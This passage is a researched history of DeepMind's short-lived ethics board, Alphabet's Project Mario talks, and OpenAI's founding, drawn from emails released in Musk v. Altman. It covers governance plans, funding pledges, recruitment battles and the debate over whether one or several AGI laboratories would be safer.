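In March 2016, seven months after the meeting, Hassabis still spoke of an ethics board as active. *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a profile in MIT Technology Review, describes an internal board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, whose names Hassabis said would probably come out "shortly". He said DeepMind's engineers did not yet need advice on ethics when they planned experiments, because "we're nowhere near anything we would be worried about". The point for now, he said, was "getting everyone up to speed". That month DeepMind's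 program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, a result most researchers had expected to take another ten years.

He may have been describing a different body from the one that met at SpaceX. The people named as attending that meeting include no lawyers and only one philosopher, Ord. "Internal" would also be a strange word for a group that included Musk and Hoffman. His description is closer to the team of philosophers, lawyers and others that Suleyman said Google was assembling in June 2015. If so, the company had a working internal panel as well as a more prominent board that met once.

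Alternatively, there may have been only one board, which continued to exist formally but did not meet. That would be possible if the review agreement had created it, and a source told the magazine 1843 in 2019 that all three founders sat on it. Hassabis may have been describing the members he hoped to recruit once Musk and Hoffman were no longer suitable. DeepMind's silence supports this reading, because reporters kept asking whether the board had met, and a company with a functioning panel could have said yes without naming anybody.

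The mix of members suggests there were two bodies, while the silence suggests there was only one, and only a list of names would settle it. If there were two, DeepMind may have had some internal oversight after August 2015, and the claim that the board never met again is true only of the SpaceX group. If there was one, Hassabis was telling a reporter about a board that had met once and would not meet again, though he may not have known that at the time.

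Hassabis told MIT Technology Review that he was also working on a similar external board, which several computing companies would share. This may have become the Partnership on AI, which researchers from Amazon, Facebook, Google (including DeepMind), IBM and Microsoft announced in September 2016. Suleyman was one of its founders. According to DeepMind (2016), its members hoped to improve public understanding and formulate best practices. If this was the shared board, it had become a forum for discussion, with far less control over AGI than the review agreement promised.

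DeepMind itself had an outside panel for a while, the Independent Review Panel, which Suleyman set up for the health division the company opened in February 2016. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more window-dressing than real oversight, according to several people who spoke to 1843. Bracken had asked whether members could have the powers of non-executive directors, and Suleyman reportedly scoffed. A DeepMind spokesperson had no recollection of this. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, defended the arrangement as more radical than Bracken had expected, because members could speak openly and had no duty of confidentiality. If Bracken's side of the story is correct, Suleyman wanted Google to submit to outside control but would not accept much of it himself.

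### Project Mario

The founders negotiated with Alphabet, Google's parent company since 2015, for a stronger replacement for the board. In these talks, called Project Mario, the two sides considered a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent members, who could have decided any dispute between the companies. Metz and colleagues report that the founders, increasingly worried about what Google would do with their inventions, tried to break away in 2017, and that Google responded with higher salaries and larger stock awards for them and their staff, and they stayed. DeepMind's managers kept seeking more independence, proposing options that included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups. Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises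 a Wall Street Journal story. The job of reviewing DeepMind's work went to an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives.

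## The emails behind OpenAI's founding

Musk had been discussing a rival to DeepMind for nearly three months when he hosted the company's ethics board in August 2015. On 25 May, Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator (YC), emailed Musk to ask whether YC should start an AI project. He thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to develop the technology first. That email and many others from OpenAI's early years are public because the two men later fell out and went to court.

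### How the emails became public

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, started a competing company, xAI, in 2023, and sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its non-profit mission. OpenAI responded that March by posting some of his emails, as Fortune (2024) reported. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* covers more emails that came out through the lawsuit in November, and OpenAI posted another batch in December. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these releases. The trial, which began in Oakland in April 2026, added many more documents, and The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists them exhibit by exhibit.

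Musk and OpenAI each had reasons to choose some documents over others. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes a law professor who explains that donors usually cannot sue a charity for changing course unless it deceived them. Musk's lawyers therefore needed evidence of promises that OpenAI would stay a non-profit, and OpenAI wanted evidence that Musk had never insisted on a non-profit. In its December post, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had started as a non-profit, "which Elon questioned", and quoted his email of 20 November 2015 in favour of "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary company with a charity beside it.

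The quotation is accurate, but the post omits another email from that month, in which Musk proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", a type of tax-exempt charity. He wrote it after a call with Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders. Brockman mentioned a call with Musk on 22 November, so Musk probably changed his mind within a couple of days.

The lawyers had less reason to be selective about remarks on DeepMind, because those remarks had little bearing on whether anyone had deceived Musk. The larger weakness of the emails is that nearly all of them come from people on OpenAI's side and leave out whatever those people said by phone or over dinner. Musk's whole reply to Altman on 25 May was "Probably worth a conversation". If they had that conversation, nobody has published a record of it.

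The trial did not settle why OpenAI's founders started it. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the advisory verdict and dismissed Musk's claims without ruling on either side's account of the founding. The witnesses also had a great deal at stake. Brockman, for example, disclosed that his share of OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

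### Altman's proposal and the June plan

Altman began his first email by saying he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had decided that the answer was "almost definitely not". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that might hire many of the field's top fifty or so researchers. A non-profit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the researchers would earn start-up-like pay if the project worked.

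On 24 June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The laboratory would try to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". He called this the distributed version of the future and said it seemed the safest. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". Seven to ten people would start work in a spare YC building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers would get a salary and shares in YC's start-ups, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. Musk replied "Agree on all" that night.

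In theory, Altman's group of five was stronger than the ethics board DeepMind's founders had asked Google for, because it had no parent company above it. An obvious flaw was that two of the five would be starting and funding the laboratory they were supposed to judge.

### Testing the origin stories

Musk had agreed to Altman's plan seven weeks before the August board meeting, so the meeting cannot be the origin of OpenAI. What he heard there may have made him more determined.

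At the trial, Musk gave a different account, tracing OpenAI back to an insult from Larry Page (Fortune, 2026). According to Metz and colleagues, the two were talking by a fire pit after dinner on the first night of a three-day birthday party for Musk in Napa Valley. Page said that people would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. Musk later called this "the last straw".

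Metz and colleagues place the party in July 2015, after Musk had agreed to the June plan. If they are right, the insult came too late to be his motive for agreeing. Isaacson dates it to 2013, well before the plan, so the quarrel could have motivated him. The later date has better support, because Metz and colleagues interviewed two of the guests and tie the party to Musk's 44th birthday. But no email from the time mentions the quarrel, so the date still depends on people's memories.

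A looser version of Musk's story is consistent with either date. *What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) summarises a 2023 podcast interview in which Musk said OpenAI came out of several discussions with Page, some at Page's house, that convinced him Page did not care about AI safety. Such discussions could easily have happened before May 2015, and would explain why Musk was receptive to Altman's email. But they don't make Musk the "prime mover" he called himself, because the earliest written proposal is Altman's.

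Musk has given another reason for the end of the friendship. In a September 2025 deposition, quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, he said that Page stopped speaking to him when Sutskever left Google for OpenAI, which was in December 2015. Metz and colleagues write that the two men stopped speaking soon after the party. Page's presence at a meeting at SpaceX in August fits the deposition a little better, though he could have attended even if the friendship had already ended.

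A few weeks after the party, Musk had dinner with Altman and several researchers at the Rosewood, a hotel in Silicon Valley. Metz and colleagues write that this dinner led to OpenAI's creation, but the plan was already at least a month old, so the dinner was more likely a step in recruiting people for it. Brockman testified that at a dinner with Musk and Altman, possibly this one, the first thing he remembered Musk asking was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" (quoted in Digitpatrox's *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head*).

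Musk's commitment grew between June and November. In June, Altman asked whether Musk might visit once a month, or at least support the project in public. By late November, Musk offered as much time as would be useful, even at the expense of SpaceX and Tesla, because he thought AI was potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat" and that his actions should follow his beliefs. The quarrel, the dinner and the board meeting may all have contributed, but the emails do not show which mattered most.

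### The argument over structure

In October Altman proposed a safety board, which he called the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. He and Musk would be its first members, and up to three others might join within a year. Musk wrote back that governance was critical, because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

By 20 November Altman had moved this power to the board of directors. The laboratory, then called YC AI, would be a non-profit with Altman, Musk and Sutskever on its board and two outsiders to be added later. Its bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity", and the researchers' contracts would refer to the rule. Musk did not mention the safety rule in his reply, but objected that the laboratory sounded like a subsidiary of YC and that paying researchers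 a salary from the non-profit along with YC stock "muddies the alignment of incentives". In the same email he suggested a company with a parallel non-profit.

He got his way on independence, and the laboratory stayed a non-profit. He also wanted a name that set it apart from DeepMind, and first suggested "Freemind", which he described as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In an exchange published in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), he turned down "Axon" because it sounded like Exxon and said the aim was "maximum freedom of action for humanity".

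### A billion dollars in pledges

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015 with $1 billion in pledges. Musk suggested the figure. On 22 November he told Brockman that they needed a much bigger number than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He said the $1 billion commitment was real, and that he would cover whatever others didn't provide.

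Two months after the launch, Musk had agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, with $10 million a year from Altman and $5 million a year from others. If they all gave for three years, the total would be $105 million, about a tenth of the announced sum. Musk gave $15.4 million in 2016 and $16 million in 2017, according to figures his money manager sent to an associate. He gave about $38 million in all. In 2023 he said publicly that he had donated roughly $100 million.

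According to The Verge's summary of its tax returns, OpenAI had revenue of about $13 million in 2016 and $33 million in 2017, mostly from donations. Musk's gifts do not match these totals exactly, because some of his money went through another non-profit, YC Org, and some paid the rent. Even so, in its first two full years OpenAI received less than a twentieth of the billion.

OpenAI had 52 employees in 2016 and could not have spent a billion dollars sensibly, so the shortfall does not prove that the pledge was false. The pledge was tested in 2017, when OpenAI's leaders concluded that they would need billions for computing power. That August, during a dispute over who would control the organisation, Musk told his money manager to keep withholding his usual quarterly gift of $5 million.

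### The contest for staff

OpenAI's first offer letters promised a salary of $175,000, plus 0.25% of each group of start-ups that YC funded while the researcher was there. On the morning of the announcement, Altman told Musk he had "just got word" that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI massive counteroffers the next day to kill the project. He wrote that DeepMind's people were "literally cornering people" at NIPS, the field's main research conference, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given a firm yes, and Altman answered that Sutskever had just given his word. The announcement went out that afternoon.

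The day after the launch, OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000, to $275,000. In return it asked them for a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers. Brockman described this to Musk in a February 2016 message included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

Altman was passing on a rumour, and the emails do not confirm that DeepMind made the counteroffers. The one DeepMind offer in Brockman's message was $250,000 a year in total, which was more than OpenAI's first offer and less than its second. The recruit who received it thought he could easily get $300,000. Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered another recruit about $1.25 million. Ian Goodfellow, whom OpenAI was trying to hire from Google, was earning $165,000 a year in cash and $600,000 in stock. Some of the people OpenAI wanted would have to give up a lot of money to join, so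 at least some of them probably believed in the mission.

Musk remembered the fight to recruit Sutskever as one of the hardest of his career, and told a podcast that it was "mostly Demis on one side and me on the other". By his account, DeepMind was competing hard for staff before OpenAI had published any research. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman to offer more pay, saying that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and would "whip" OpenAI if it failed to hire the best people.

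### Counterweight and other motives

Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) describes OpenAI's founding as in large part an attempt to develop AGI before Google and Hassabis. The 2015 emails support this. In the earliest, written before there was anyone to recruit or any public to win over, Altman told Elon Musk he wanted someone other than Google to develop AGI first. However, Musk had tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind, and Altman may have chosen the argument most likely to interest him.

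Altman's mission in June was to create "the first general AI", which would have put OpenAI in the position he did not want Google to hold. Musk later used the word "counterweight", which describes the more modest aim of staying close enough to Google to keep it from being the only builder of AGI. He used it in emails in 2018, when he had decided that OpenAI was failing in that role, and again in 2023.

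Wide distribution of AI is the best documented of the other motives. It appears in Altman's June email, in "Freemind" and in the announcement, and it explains what OpenAI was supposed to do if it won the race. There is less evidence that freedom from shareholders was a motive. Musk's draft of the announcement called OpenAI "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns", yet less than three weeks earlier he had suggested an ordinary company. In December 2016 he wrote that making it a non-profit might have been a mistake, because it reduced the sense of urgency. He seems to have valued non-profit status mainly as a way to compete with DeepMind.

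The founders presented OpenAI with recruitment in mind. Musk told Altman on 8 December that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". Brockman wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group and to talk about humanity winning rather than any one company, because he thought that would appeal to researchers. The opening paragraphs that Musk and Altman drafted for the announcement do not mention Google or DeepMind. The closest they come to the private emails is a wish that AI should not be concentrated in the hands of a few. The public version did not contradict the emails, but it did not reveal that the founders had a particular opponent in mind.

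Metz and colleagues write that Musk was also motivated by anger at losing DeepMind. His 2015 emails neither confirm nor exclude this. The best evidence for it comes from 2017, when he demanded majority ownership and initial control of a proposed for-profit OpenAI. This suggests that he objected less to concentrated control than to Google having it, although he might also have concluded, after watching a rival pull ahead for two years, that only he could move fast enough. Altman, testifying as a defendant, said that the founders did not think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are", a remark clearly aimed at Musk.

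### One careful laboratory or several

Hassabis and OpenAI's founders all thought AGI could be dangerous. They disagreed about how many laboratories should be trying to build it.

A laboratory with no close rival can stop to check its work without being overtaken. Once it has a rival, both lose more by delaying. More laboratories also mean more chances for a fatal mistake. If, for illustration, each of five laboratories had an independent 10% chance of building a disastrous system, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

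The opposing argument is that the single laboratory might not be careful, and nobody could then correct it. This was a reason to worry about Google if Page really thought the best intelligence should win. In March 2016 Brockman described OpenAI's alternative to a Wired fact-checker, writing that many AI systems with about the same capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check". If he was right, the 41% matters much less, because the other four laboratories could contain the fifth one's mistake.

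The dispute therefore depends on whether rivals would stay roughly equal. They would not in a hard takeoff, an intelligence explosion so fast that nobody else has time to respond. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander raised this problem in "Should AI Be Open?", published on his blog Slate Star Codex six days after OpenAI's launch. Sutskever's summary for his colleagues was that if a hard takeoff happens, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then sharing everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. This objection to openness would not apply to a second laboratory that kept its results secret, though such a laboratory would still put pressure on the first one to hurry.

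On 2 January 2016, Hassabis emailed Musk a link to Alexander's post. The version of the email released in 2024 hid his name, but a document from the 2026 trial, transcribed in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), identifies him as the sender. He wrote that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem", and that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. He said he would like to hear Musk's counter-arguments.

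This email is rare evidence of what a DeepMind founder wrote about AI risk in private at the time. Two months earlier, Hassabis had told an audience at the British Museum that most of the people worrying were not in the field. In the email, he relied on one of those outsiders, and on an argument about sudden, uncontrollable progress, to criticise a competitor. He had some interest in criticising OpenAI's openness, because it helped OpenAI to recruit. That May, Brockman told Musk that Google's policy staff also feared OpenAI would persuade the public that keeping AI secret was wrong. But Google also stood to gain from reading a rival's research. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, argued in 2018 that publishing helped Google "for free", since it could copy any advance and use it at scale. Hassabis's complaint was therefore not purely self-serving, which makes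 the email better evidence that his concern was real.

Musk forwarded it to his colleagues, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He wrote that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He explained that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, at least for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup".

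OpenAI later used this exchange to argue that Musk had always known the mission did not require giving AGI away. The earlier emails support that reading, since Altman had written in June 2015 about deciding what to open-source, and in October about a second key. But Sutskever's answer weakened the case for having several laboratories. If OpenAI stopped sharing its science as AGI approached, and its rivals could not keep up by themselves, everyone else would have to trust OpenAI alone.

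In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). They said it would therefore be a bad idea to give Musk a structure in which he could become a dictator himself. Musk replied the same day that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until Brockman and Sutskever committed to staying.
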